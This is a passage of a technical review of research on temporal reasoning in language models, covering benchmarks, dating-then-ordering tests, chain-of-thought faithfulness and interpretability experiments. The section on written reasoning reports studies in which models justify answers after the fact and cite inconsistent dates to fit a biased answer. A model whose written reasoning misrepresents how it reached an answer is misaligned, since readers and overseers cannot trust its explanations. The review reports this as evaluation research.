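None of these conclusions is justified. The two benchmarks differ in prompt length, number of steps, form of answer, and whether the model could have known the facts. The comparison also pits GPT-4 against GPT-4o, which is the better model. As with CofCA's unmatched question sets, a gap in scores between the benchmarks reflects both lost recall and a change in difficulty.

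The remedy is to change only whether the model needs its memory. Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, did this with 600 puzzles in two versions. Each puzzle gives several clues, and the model has to list every date that fits them all. A puzzle in this style might ask for a Thursday in November of the year the Berlin Wall fell, which leaves five dates. The second version spells out the year, 1989, so the model can work the puzzle without knowing any history. Without tools, OpenAI's models scored as follows:

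| Model | Facts to recall | Dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3% | 41.8% |

GPT-4.1 and the much smaller GPT-5-nano did almost equally well on the puzzles when given the dates. Without the dates, GPT-4.1 scored more than twice as high, presumably because a larger model stores more facts. Separate tests of real and invented events could not have shown this. Giving the dates also shortens the work a little, so some of GPT-5's 29-point gain may not come from recall.

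In these puzzles, the model had to recall a date before it could start. A test with a real passage supplies the dates, so the model can answer either from the passage or from memory. The gap that Wang and Dong measured therefore shows how much harder the questions are when the model must recall dates, but not how much it relies on memory when it could use the passage instead.

Test of Time could support the other kind of paired comparison. Its Wikidata extracts replace real names, so an evaluator could restore them and ask the same questions about the same number of facts in the same order. Any difference in accuracy would then have to come from the names.

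### Learned patterns in place of learned facts

Invented events stop a model from recalling the answer, but it may still have learned how questions of this type work. Abbood and colleagues tested this by training six small models on questions about time and checking whether the improvement carried over to other questions of the same kind.

They used Test of Time and TRAM, a multiple-choice benchmark, and divided each into "arithmetic" questions, which require calculation, and "semantic" questions, about relations such as before and after. The semantic questions in Test of Time are built from random graphs. In training, a model wrote several answers to each question and was rewarded for the correct ones, which made similar answers more likely in future. The table shows the average change in accuracy in percentage points.

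| Trained on | New questions from the same set | Questions of the same kind from the other benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Test of Time, arithmetic | +7.6 | −3.2 |
| Test of Time, semantic | +6.8 | 0.0 |
| TRAM, arithmetic | +23.1 | +0.8 |
| TRAM, semantic | +15.2 | +1.1 |

After training on questions about E69 and R17, all six models improved on that set, but they were hardly any better at putting events in order on another test.

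The large gains on TRAM partly reflect the models learning to format their answers. Training on TRAM's arithmetic questions also raised scores on its semantic questions by 11.1 points. When Abbood and colleagues read the answers, they found that the models had mostly learned to give a single letter in the required form. Before training, one model scored 10% on the semantic questions, below the 25% expected from random guessing among four letters.

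Test of Time may have a similar problem. Its 2,800 questions are 560 distinct questions, each with its facts in five different orders. Unless Abbood and colleagues kept the five versions together when they split the data, some of the test questions were training questions with the facts rearranged, and part of the 6.8-point gain comes from memory.

Test of Time and UnSeenTimeQA are both public, so a newer model may have trained on them, and its score may then partly reflect practice with the format or even memorized answers. Generating new questions is easy because the graphs and durations are random. A model won't have memorized the answers to these, but practice could still help because they have the same form.

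### Knowing events and knowing how time works

Abbood and colleagues concluded that knowledge matters more than reasoning on benchmarks about time. They based this on GPT-4o's ratings of about 8,500 training questions from eight benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question from 0 (no demand) to 5 (the highest demand) on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, verbal comprehension and everyday knowledge. Quantitative reasoning was the single greatest demand in only 15 of the questions, and logical reasoning in one.

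They then trained the six models on different selections of questions, some requiring more logical than quantitative reasoning and others the reverse, and estimated how each ability changed. Whichever selection they trained on, the models improved most, on average, on questions that called for everyday knowledge, knowledge of the social sciences and verbal comprehension. In another experiment, training on hard maths and logic problems unrelated to time improved the models' logical and quantitative reasoning, but their accuracy on the questions about time barely changed (−0.06 points).

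Knowledge of history doesn't help with questions about invented events, but these questions can still depend heavily on what a model has read about how time works, such as the fact that some years have 366 days. In the arithmetic half of Test of Time, where entities have made-up names or none, the five models averaged 86% on questions about time zones and 15% on questions about durations. Some of the duration errors involved leap years. Fatemi and colleagues suspect that time zones were easier because so much online text explains them.

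Questions about invented events can also require knowledge of how people use words, which a model can legitimately take from training. *TRAVELER* (Kenneweg, Deigmöller and colleagues, 2025) gave models between 5 and 100 invented household events at a time, such as Tom washing a mug in the kitchen. Some questions named a date, some used words like "yesterday", and others used vague expressions, as in "Did Tom just wash a mug in the kitchen?" Calculation can't settle how recent an event must be to count as having "just" happened, so Kenneweg and colleagues surveyed people about how they use the word. The four models tested, of which GPT-4 was the strongest, did worst on the vague questions, and they also got worse as the number of events grew.

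The random-graph questions and the logistics plans leave much less room for such patterns, because R17 has no typical length and the logistics steps have random durations. In the published plans, one truck takes five minutes to drive between two locations, while loading a single package takes more than two hours. The finding about knowledge therefore probably applies less to these tests than to the other material Abbood and colleagues analysed, much of which comes from Wikipedia.

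The finding also has weaknesses. The ratings come from GPT-4o, and when Abbood and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite rate the same questions, the two models' ratings for everyday knowledge differed widely. GPT-4o's ratings averaged 1.96 and Gemini's 0.36, and the two matched on only 27% of the questions. GPT-4o seems to have rated a question as demanding when its topic was specialised, such as German political parties, even if the prompt supplied every fact the model needed. That is a serious flaw here, because it counts a question as a test of knowledge even when a reader with no knowledge could answer it. With Gemini's ratings, the models still gained more on knowledge than on reasoning, but mainly on knowledge of the social sciences, and the gain in verbal comprehension disappeared.

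The averages also hide large differences between the models. Most of the gain in knowledge came from the two Llama models, which started far behind the others. With those two excluded, logical reasoning improved more than either everyday or social-science knowledge in three of the six training selections. In all six selections, the Gemma model with 4 billion parameters gained more in logical reasoning than in any kind of knowledge.

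All six models are small by current standards, with 3 to 12 billion parameters. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on TRAM's arithmetic questions improved its arithmetic on Test of Time by 3.7 points, almost as much as on TRAM itself (3.9). Abbood and colleagues regard the results for this model as mixed, and one model isn't enough to show whether larger models generally carry skills from one test to another. If they do, the small models' failure to do so is weak evidence about the systems people use today.

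An evaluator could directly measure how much a model relies on learned patterns by inventing events that break them. One version of a story might include an invented war that lasts four years and an invented football match that lasts two hours, and a second version could swap the two durations. Both versions state every date, so a model that uses only the dates should do equally well on both. If it does worse on the second, it is relying on what it learned about how long wars and matches usually last, even though neither event appears in its training data.

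## Ordering events whose dates the model knows

Using invented events removes recall from the test. An evaluator can instead control for recall by first checking that a model can date each of several real events and then asking it to put them in order. If the model dates every event correctly but still gets the order wrong, the error is not due to not knowing the dates.

### Checking the dates first

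Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman (2025), in *Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Understand Chronology?*, designed such a test with finance in mind. Researchers who ask a model to "predict" past share prices sometimes tell it to use only information from before a certain date, to avoid lookahead bias. This instruction can work only if the model can identify what came before that date.

They collected more than 1,000 events from Wikipedia's timeline of the twentieth century and asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, for the year of each one in a separate query. They dropped every event that it dated wrongly and drew 100 from the rest, one for each year of the century. They then picked between 2 and 100 of these at random, shuffled them, and told GPT-4.1 to return the list from earliest to latest without commentary. They repeated this 20 times for each list length.

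No two of the 100 events share a year, so the years GPT-4.1 gave in the dating check are enough to sort any list. A model that recalled those years again and compared them would make no mistakes.

One of the study's measures is exact match, the share of lists in which every event is in the right place. Another is Kendall's tau, which compares events two at a time. If C pairs are in the right order and D pairs are in the wrong order, then for a list of n events:

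tau = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The denominator is the total number of pairs. Tau is 1 for a list in the correct order, −1 for a reversed one, and 0 on average for a random one.

Suppose a model is asked to order the sinking of the Titanic (1912), the Russian Revolution (1917), the Moon landing (1969), the fall of the Berlin Wall (1989) and Mandela's release (1990). If it swaps the last two, it gets nine of the ten pairs right, so Kendall's tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, while the exact-match score is 0.

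### Most pairs right, most lists wrong

GPT-4.1 sorted every list of two events correctly and no list of 20. The last column is a prediction explained below.

| Events in the list | Pairs | Kendall's tau | Exact match | Predicted exact match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
| 5 | 10 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 20 | 190 | 0.87 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
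| 100 | 4,950 | 0.66 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Tau can be high while exact match is close to zero, as it is at 10 and 20 events, because an exact match requires every pair of events to be in the right order. The share of pairs in the right order is (1 + tau)/2, so a tau of 0.88 means that about 94% of pairs are right. A list of five events has ten pairs. If each pair independently had a 94% chance of being right, all ten would be right 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 54% of the time. With ten events and 45 pairs, all would be right about 6% of the time.

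This is only a rough guide, because pairs are not independent. A model that moves the Titanic to the end of the list above makes one mistake but puts four pairs in the wrong order. The sample is also only 20 lists, so the 0.45 for five events has a margin of error of about 0.23 either way and is compatible with the prediction. Even the perfect score on two events doesn't show that GPT-4.1 never gets a pair wrong, since a model that is right 94% of the time would get 20 out of 20 almost three times in ten.

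GPT-4.1's exact match collapsed at five events because the model made occasional mistakes, and a longer list gives it more chances to make one. Its accuracy on pairs barely changed up to 20 events, then fell to about 83% at 100 events. The growing number of pairs doesn't explain that fall.

A wrong list is more informative here than a right one, because it shows that GPT-4.1 failed to use dates it could state when asked directly. A right answer could come from recalled dates, a memorized order, or a rough sense of the period. A memorized order is less likely because few writers would have compared two events drawn at random from a century, but Wikipedia's timeline lists all of these events in sequence.

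### Do wider gaps help?

A model that compares exact years should order events 5 years apart as easily as events 500 years apart, while a model with only a rough sense of when things happened should do much better when the gaps are wide. To test the effect of gaps, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman chose 30 events from the Roman annexation of southern Britain in AD 43 to the death of Pope Francis in 2025. GPT-4.1 passed the dating check on 24 of them. It ordered 100% of two-event lists entirely correctly, 55% of five-event lists, 20% of ten-event lists and 0% of lists with 15 or more events.

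They conclude that wide gaps make ordering easier, but the evidence is thin. The exact-match scores are within each other's margins of error. The average tau is 0.92, against 0.85 for the twentieth century, but the twentieth-century average includes lists of 50 and 100 events, which the other test did not use. For the four lengths that both tests used, the averages are 0.93 and 0.91.

The gaps between events were also not always wide. Nine of the 30 events date from 1993 or later, so a longer list probably included several events only a few years apart.

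### Reciting the presidents

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman ran the same test on 43 US presidents, leaving out Grover Cleveland and Donald Trump because their terms were not consecutive. For the dating check, they used the year each president took office. GPT-4.1 often dropped names from the list or added presidents who weren't on it, so they removed those names before calculating tau.

| Names in the list | Exact match | Kendall's tau | Lists with names left out | Lists with names added |
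|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.932 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.929 | 20% | 0% |
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.948 | 55% | 20% |
| 40 | 0.00 | 0.989 | 15% | 85% |
| 43 | 0.00 | 1.000 | 5% | 95% |

Tau was lower when GPT-4.1 sorted 20 random presidents than when it sorted all 43. This makes sense if the model was reciting a sequence it had seen many times in training, because to sort the 20 it would have to skip more than half of the names and still keep the rest in order. It would be strange if the model were comparing dates, because 20 names make only 190 pairs, while 43 make 903.

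The added names also suggest recitation. With all 43 names in the prompt, a model that recited the complete sequence would add Cleveland and Trump, and GPT-4.1 added an average of 1.65 names per list. Because of these additions, exact match is zero even though tau is perfect.

The study's tally doesn't quite match this, since it lists Barack Obama and Joe Biden as the most frequent additions over all list lengths. That may come from the scoring, which counts a name as added if its position in the answer is beyond the length of the original list. If the model inserts Cleveland and Trump, Obama and Biden move past that point and are counted instead.

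GPT-4.1 had its lowest tau on the list of 100 twentieth-century events, which was also complete, so complete sets are not easier to sort in general. Nobody recites those 100 events in order, so the model had no sequence to recall.

### Filtering and checking for anachronisms

In another task, GPT-4.1 was given all 43 names in random order and had to pick out the presidents born in Ohio or Virginia, then sort them by when they served. It never picked the right 15 in 100 attempts. Every answer included James Buchanan (born in Pennsylvania) and Millard Fillmore (New York). When it had to pick presidents whose first names begin with A, B or C, it was right twice in 100 attempts and often used surnames instead, so most answers included Biden and Van Buren. When it was given the 15 presidents born in Ohio or Virginia and only had to sort them, it got 44% of the lists completely right.

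The dating check tests whether a model knows when presidents took office but not where they were born, so some of the failures on this task may be gaps in recall. Gaps in recall don't explain the failures of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though. It picked the right Ohio and Virginia presidents in 2 of 100 attempts when it answered directly and 98 of 100 when it could reason first, so it must have known the birthplaces.

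GPT-4.1 was much better at spotting anachronisms, such as George Washington joining a Zoom call. In batches of 6 or 20 statements about what presidents could have done in office, it judged 98% to 99.8% correctly. The published scores for batches of 10 are identical to those of another experiment, probably by mistake. A rough idea of the period is usually enough to answer these questions. Some of the errors were close calls, but the model also accepted that George W. Bush could have used generative AI while in office.

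Questions about overlapping lives were harder. To decide whether Thomas Jefferson, James Madison and James Monroe were ever alive at the same time, a model has to find the latest birth (1758) and the earliest death (1826) and compare them. As the groups grew, GPT-4.1 more often answered "no" when the answer was yes. In batches where every group had overlapped, it was right for 87% of pairs, 80% of groups of three and 62% of groups of four. When the lives had not all overlapped, it was right at least 91% of the time for every group size.

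### Models that could date events but not order them

Walat, Abdallah and colleagues (2025), in *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs*, had already found a gap between how well older models date events and how well they order them. They collected events that took place between 1750 and 2023 from Wikipedia's pages on individual years. In one test, a model had to give an event's year. In the other, it was given two events and had to answer "True" or "False" to "Did A happen before B?"

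They did not limit the second test to events that a model had dated correctly, so its scores mix failures of recall with failures of ordering. A simple calculation helps to separate the two. If a model can correctly date a share p of events, it can date both events in about p² of the pairs. If it compares the years in those pairs and guesses on the rest, it should be right on (1 + p²)/2 of all pairs. The third column of the table gives this figure.

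| Model | Year correct | Expected on pairs | Pairs 5 years apart | Pairs 30 years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 77.0% | 80% | 64.0% | 79.4% |
| Command R+ | 75.5% | 79% | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| Jamba 1.5 | 75.4% | 78% | 50.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemma 2 (27B) | 70.5% | 75% | 36.8% | 42.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32B) | 62.9% | 70% | 57.5% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 52.8% | 64% | 50.8% | 51.0% |

When events were five years apart, all six models did worse than they would have by comparing the dates they knew. Jamba could date three quarters of the events, but its answers about order were no better than chance. The expected figures are too low for pairs 30 years apart, because a model that is a few years off on both dates would still get the order right.

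A model that gives the same answer to nearly every question would score about 50% here, which may be what Jamba and Llama did. Gemma's scores below 50% probably include replies that contained neither "True" nor "False", since the scoring looked for the expected word. (Gemma, Qwen and Jamba have identical scores at 1, 10 and 100 years, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves those gaps out.)

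GPT-4's score rose steadily with the gap between events, from 56.9% for events one year apart to 86.6% for events a century apart, as one would expect from a model with a rough sense of when things happened. If GPT-4 had compared the exact years it could state, it should have done about as well on the one-year pairs as on the others. The version tested dates from 2023, and the other models are also old, so these scores are weak evidence about current systems.

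### Letting the model reason first

In the main sorting tests, GPT-4.1 had to return only the list. To choose the first event in a list of 20, it had to find the earliest of 20 dates without writing any of them down.

Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman also gave the presidents to GPT-5, which can work through a problem in hidden text before it answers. With reasoning effort set to medium or high, it sorted every list perfectly at all ten lengths, from 2 names to 43. At low effort, it missed one list out of 200. At minimal effort, it got only 15% of the lists of 20 right. (In a two-page version of the study, Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman group low effort with the weak settings, which the full results contradict.)

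Claude 3.7 Sonnet also improved when it could reason first, but the size of the gain is unclear because the paper's figures conflict. The main text gives an exact-match rate of 100% at every list length, while an appendix table shows the rate falling in even steps to 55% at 43 names.

The perfect scores are only for presidents, and a model can sort presidents by reciting them. Claude appears to have done this in the published extract from its reasoning on a list of 30 names. It wrote out the presidents from Washington onwards with their terms in office, marked some as "not on the list", and then copied out the rest. It included the years, but the names were already in order before it used the list it had been given. GPT-5 may have done the same, but OpenAI doesn't release GPT-5's reasoning, and Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman don't report its results on the twentieth-century events, where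 recitation would be much harder.

If a model first wrote out the dates of these events, such as "Moon landing, 1969" and "Berlin Wall, 1989", it would only have to sort years already in its context. Allen-Zhu and Li's small models needed this step to compare even two people. Writing the dates out also lets an evaluator tell failures of recall, where a year is wrong, from failures of inference, where the years are right but the order is wrong.

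An evaluator could measure how much this step matters by giving a model the same verified events in three ways: as a plain list, with an instruction to write each year before sorting, and with the years supplied. If the model scored the same when it wrote the years as when it was given them, but much lower with the plain list, the difficulty would lie in using recalled dates without writing them down. Wongchamcharoen and Glasserman did not run this comparison on GPT-4.1.

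A model can also get the order wrong when it has both dates in front of it. *SAGE* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI assistants, gives the example of a user who asked whether they had set up their router or their thermostat first. The system found both dates, 15 January for the router and 10 February for the thermostat, but the model answered that the thermostat came first.

Higher reasoning effort did not narrow the gap between real and invented passages in MemoReason, but those passages already supplied the facts, so the model had less need to write down what it recalled.

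### Results from 2026

Nobody seems to have repeated the dating check on the models of 2026, though two recent studies tested newer models on events without dates.

In *Put the World Back*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose the chronological order of six to eight news summaries from four options. The prompt also included a series of scores for how hostile or cooperative the events were and, normally, the events' dates, which were not matched to the summaries. Without the dates, GLM-5.3-Flash's accuracy fell from 52% to 12%. Random guessing would give 25%, but many runs never settled on an answer. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 43% without dates, which Huang and colleagues attribute mostly to its memory of the events.

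Huang and colleagues also had a language model read GLM-5.3-Flash's reasoning and label the method that decided each answer. Without dates in the prompt, the model ordered the events by dates it recalled in 47% of runs. Even if every correct answer came from those runs, only about a quarter of them would have succeeded, which is no better than guessing. They didn't check whether the model knew the dates, so the failures could come from poor recall, poor ordering or both.

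*Time Present and Time Past* (Sobhani, Sayeedi and colleagues, 2026) asked nine recent models, including GPT-5.2, to sort changes to Bangladeshi customs rules after removing their dates. All nine could reason before answering. Across all the tasks in the study, models needed the correct official text to answer reliably, and even that was not always enough. Reasoning can help a model use the dates it has, but it can't replace a date that is in neither the model's memory nor the prompt.

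Given GPT-5's results, the strongest current models can probably sort 20 events they can date if they are free to reason first. It is less clear how well they would do without writing out their reasoning.

### What written reasoning proves

The labels that Huang and colleagues used are reliable only if the model's written reasoning produced its answer. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) points out that reasoning written before an answer did not necessarily cause it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls an answer "pre-committed" if the model settled on it before starting to reason. A model could write "the Wall fell in 1989 and Mandela left prison in 1990, so the Wall came first" either because it needed the dates to work out the order or because it had stored the order and was justifying its answer.

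Asking the question in both directions can expose such justifications. Qiu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Are Large Language Models Temporally Grounded?* by replacing "before" with "after" in questions about events described in a supplied text. Even in its best setting, GPT-4 gave the same yes/no answer to both versions of 27% of the questions, though one answer had to be wrong.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested models on facts they had to recall, including the release dates of films. They wrote 4,834 pairs of opposite questions and collected ten answers to each question, with written reasoning. They flagged a pair if the model was much more accurate on one version than on the other and its errors matched its general tendency to answer "yes" or "no" to that type of question. The share of flagged pairs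 ranged from 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking to 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini.

In many of the flagged pairs, the model cited different facts to support each answer. It would give one release date for a film when asked whether that film came out later than another, and a different date when the question was reversed. Arcuschin and colleagues think the model was biased towards an answer and then produced facts to fit it. They acknowledge that the wording of the question might instead affect which date the model recalls.

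Either explanation weakens the dating check, because a model that gives the right year when asked directly may use a different year when it compares two events. An evaluator can reduce this problem by checking the dates the model writes during the ordering task.

Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is better for casting doubt on an answer than for confirming it. A wrong date or a step that doesn't follow is good reason to distrust the answer. Correct reasoning is weaker evidence, because a model can produce it for an answer it reached another way.

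*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* tests whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by cutting the reasoning short and asking for the answer. If a model already answers "the Wall" after writing only the first date, it did not need to write the second. This doesn't prove that it had stored the order, since Greenblatt's results suggest that a strong model can recall and combine two facts without writing them down.

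Changing a date in the reasoning is more informative. An evaluator could replace 1989 with 1991 in the model's text and let the model continue. If the answer changes to Mandela, the model was using the written dates. If it stays the same, the answer came from something else, or the model corrected the error.

Reasoning is stronger evidence when the model fails without it. GPT-5 sorted 35% of the lists of 20 presidents correctly with its reasoning turned off and all of them at medium effort, so the reasoning must have contributed for many of those lists. Because the reasoning was hidden, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether GPT-5 was comparing dates or reciting the presidents and skipping those not on the list.

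## What happens inside the model

Researchers who have a model's weights can study its internal calculations as well as the text it writes. They can look for a date in those calculations, alter it, and see whether the answer changes.

### Reading and changing activations

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an activation. It then revises these lists in a series of layers. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers per token. Attention heads in each layer carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network then processes each token's list separately. After the last layer, the model predicts the next token from the final token's list.

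If a model recalls Messi's birth year while answering "Was Ronaldo born before Messi?", the year has to appear somewhere in its activations, the lists of numbers it computes. To look for it, researchers record the activations for many names and fit a formula, called a probe, that predicts each person's birth year from them. If the probe works, the activations contain the year. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out that this doesn't prove the model uses it. A model might encode Messi's birth year whenever his name appears, along with his height and nationality, and still answer from a memorized order of births.

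To find out what a model uses, researchers change activations partway through the calculation and let the model finish. The studies below do this in three ways:

- They push an activation along the direction that a probe associates with earlier or later years.
- They run the model on two prompts that differ in one detail, such as a year, and copy an activation from one run into the other (activation patching).
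- They stop one token from receiving information from another (attention blocking).

If patching an activation changes the model's answer, that activation contributed to the answer, at least for the prompts tested. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) warns that patching results depend on the choice of prompts and measure, and that they don't reveal a model's whole method.

### A direction for birth years

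El-Shangiti and colleagues applied these methods to questions like the one about Ronaldo and Messi. They first asked Llama 3 8B, a Meta model, for people's birth years and dropped anyone whose year it got wrong. They then wrote 5,000 yes/no questions, each comparing two of the remaining people. The model answered 75.6% correctly with the best of ten wordings and did no better than chance with the worst.

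They kept only the correct answers and fitted a probe to the activations at the end of each name. The probe accounted for more than 80% of the variation in birth years (R² above 0.8), so a few directions among thousands were enough to recover roughly when someone was born.

Next, they pushed the activation for the second name along the probe's main direction and left the first name's unchanged. This flipped the answer more often than a push along a random direction. The effect appeared only in about the first half of the layers. Two other models, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, showed a similar pattern.

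This is evidence that the models recalled two years and compared them. If they had memorized the order of each pair instead, altering the year attached to Messi's name should not change the answer. They are also unlikely to have memorized the order of most pairs of people picked from a database. The results for latitude also fit this account. Llama 3 was barely better than chance at judging which of two places was further north, and the push had little more effect than a random one.

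However, the measure counts any change of answer as a success. Ronaldo was born in 1985, so moving Messi's birth year from 1987 to 2020 should not change the answer to which of them was born first. Some answers may therefore have changed because the push disrupted the model. The comparison with a random direction only partly addresses this, because most directions probably correspond to nothing the model uses. A stricter test would compare against a push along the direction for an unrelated property, such as fame, and check that each answer matched the new birth year. El-Shangiti and colleagues also did not explore how much the results depend on the size of the push.

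Keeping only correct answers also leaves lucky guesses in the analysis. If Llama 3 worked out some answers and guessed the rest, a score of 75.6% means that it worked out about 51% and guessed another 24% correctly, so nearly a third of the "correct" pairs would be lucky guesses. The analysis excludes the wrong answers, even though the model could recall both birth years in those cases. Those answers could show what it does instead of comparing the years.

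*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* suggests what that might be. It tested comparisons of ten properties, such as the lengths of rivers, but not birth years. For the smallest models, a simple formula based on surface cues predicted the choices better than the numbers the models gave. The order of mention was the cue with the largest effect. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size that El-Shangiti and colleagues studied, were no more likely to use their numbers when those numbers were accurate, but models with 32 billion parameters were more likely to do so. Models of every size used their numbers more when they could write out their reasoning. So the recall-and-compare method is probably more common in larger models than in the three whose activations El-Shangiti and colleagues altered.

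Of those three models, Qwen2.5 7B provides the weakest evidence, because it gave the right birth year at most 41% of the time and answered at most 58% of the comparisons correctly.

### Comparing numbers in the prompt

El-Shangiti and colleagues found where a birth year affects the answer, but not how the model compares two of them. The most detailed account of a comparison comes from Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B pairs of two-digit numbers and asked for the larger. The model works as follows:

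1. It represents each number by how far its activation lies along a particular direction.
2. An attention head in layer 14 copies the first number to the second number's token, so that one activation holds both.
3. Units in that layer's feed-forward network compare the numbers within limited ranges.
4. Units in layer 15 combine these partial comparisons into a signal for which number is larger.

This signal specifies a position in the prompt instead of a number. When Hindupur and colleagues copied activations from a run on 60 and 10 into a run on 3 and 10, the model answered 3. The copied activations specified the first number, which was 3 in the second run.

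Qwen2.5 7B was also in the birth-year study, where the push stopped having any effect at around layer 16. That is about where it should stop if the model compares recalled years with the same mechanism it uses for numbers in the prompt, because the comparison would be finished by then. This evidence is only suggestive, because nobody seems to have tested whether the same units are involved, and the model was bad at comparing birth years.

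Research on how models handle years in the prompt has mostly used GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019. The standard test asks a model to continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1645 to the year 16", where any two digits above 45 are correct. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) reports that GPT-2 small got every item right and the much stronger Llama-3-8B got none. Llama-3 failed because of how it splits years, not because of how it understands time. It splits a year into three digits followed by one, so a prompt that ends in two digits is unlike anything it normally sees.

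Full dates cause similar problems. In *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025), the string "20250312" (12 March 2025) is split into "202", "503" and "12", so only the day stays in one piece. When models had to judge whether two differently written dates were the same, probes showed that they reassembled the pieces over several layers, and that larger models did so earlier. Accuracy was up to 10 points lower on uncommon dates, such as historical ones. A model can therefore put two events in the wrong order because it misread a date, even if it compares dates correctly.

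Close dates may be harder for a different reason. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that models comparing amounts with units make more mistakes when the amounts are close, and that partial cues explain their choices better than a comparison on one common scale. If models compare dates the same way, using years and months as separate cues, they should make the most mistakes on dates a few weeks apart in different years.

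### How a year selects a fact

Other studies trace what happens when a question supplies the year and the model has to recall what was true then.

Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, looked for attention heads that specialise in questions about time. For each fact, they estimated how much each connection in the model contributes to the right answer and kept the important ones as a network. They did this for facts that change, such as who was president of South Korea in 1999, 2004 and 2009, and for facts that don't, such as the colour of the inside of a fruit. A few heads, which they call temporal heads, appeared in almost all the networks for changing facts and in none of the others.

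They then disabled these heads. The first two score columns show the average probability of the right answer, and the last shows the score on general trivia questions.

| Model | Heads disabled | Changing facts | Unchanging facts | Trivia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 29.7% → 25.6% | 61.8% → 61.7% | 55.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1 | 22.4% → 19.8% | 62.7% → 62.6% | 49.7 → 49.5 |
| Phi-3-mini | 1 | 35.4% → 26.0% | 59.8% → 60.6% | 46.8 → 46.2 |

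The damage is modest and specific to facts that change with time. The right answers kept 73% to 88% of their original probability, so most of the computation must happen elsewhere. The heads also responded, more weakly, to descriptions of a year, such as the year of the Athens Olympics, which suggests that they do more than detect digits.

Park and colleagues also used a temporal head to correct a mistake by Llama 2. They recorded the head's output while the model correctly answered prompts about one year, then added that output while the model processed another prompt about the same year, which it had got wrong. The model's answer changed from Vladimir Putin to Dmitry Medvedev, which was correct.

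Not every model seems to have such heads. *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026) repeated the search and found them in Google's Gemma 2 2B, but not in Qwen3-4B or Llama 3.2 1B.

### Two routes from "in 2010" to Real Madrid

Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) give a fuller account in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for". They kept only subjects for which a model answered correctly for at least two years that had different answers, which showed that the year affected its answer.

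They began with attention blocking, to find out which words need to receive information from the year:

1. They ran the model normally and noted the probability of "Real Madrid".
2. They ran it again, but stopped the tokens of Ronaldo's name from receiving anything from "2010" in nine neighbouring layers.
3. They moved this block through the network and recorded how much the probability fell each time.
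4. They did the same for "played" and for the last word, "for".

Blocking the name hurt most in the early to middle layers, and blocking the last word of the prompt hurt from the middle layers onwards. Blocking "played" made little difference. Information about the year therefore seems to reach the answer by two routes, one through the player's name and the other directly to the last word.

Next, they used patching to see what the year does to the name:

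1. They ran the 2010 prompt and saved the activation at the end of Ronaldo's name in one layer.
2. They ran the same prompt with 2020, when the answer is Juventus, and replaced that activation with the saved one.
3. They compared the scores of the possible answers with those from the normal 2020 run, and repeated the test for every layer.

The patch raised the score of the 2010 answer and lowered the score of the 2020 answer. If a subject had answers from other years, the scores of those answers barely changed. The effect was strongest in the middle layers.

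Niwa and colleagues tested whether the patch carried only a general sense of "2010" that would fit any player. They estimated the average change in the activations of other people's names when the year switches from 2020 to 2010, then applied that change to Ronaldo's. In all four models, this reproduced at most about a quarter of the patch's effect, so most of what the year adds to the name is specific to the person.

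The direct route was tested by taking only the signal that the last word receives from "2010" and adding it to the 2020 run. This closed 37% to 49% of the gap between the two runs. When the feed-forward networks at the last word were also frozen, the signal had almost no effect, so those networks must turn the year into a preference for a club.

Finally, they let only the name, only the last word, both or neither receive information from the year. The separate gains from the two routes added up to almost exactly the gain from having both, and weakening one route did not strengthen the other. Of the questions that benefited from either route, 73% to 82% benefited from both. The route through the name supplied 64% to 75% of the gain for political offices, but only 20% to 46% for sports teams.

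These results cover one English sentence pattern, in which the year comes before the name. If the year came after the name, it could not affect the name's activation, because information in these models passes only from earlier words to later ones.

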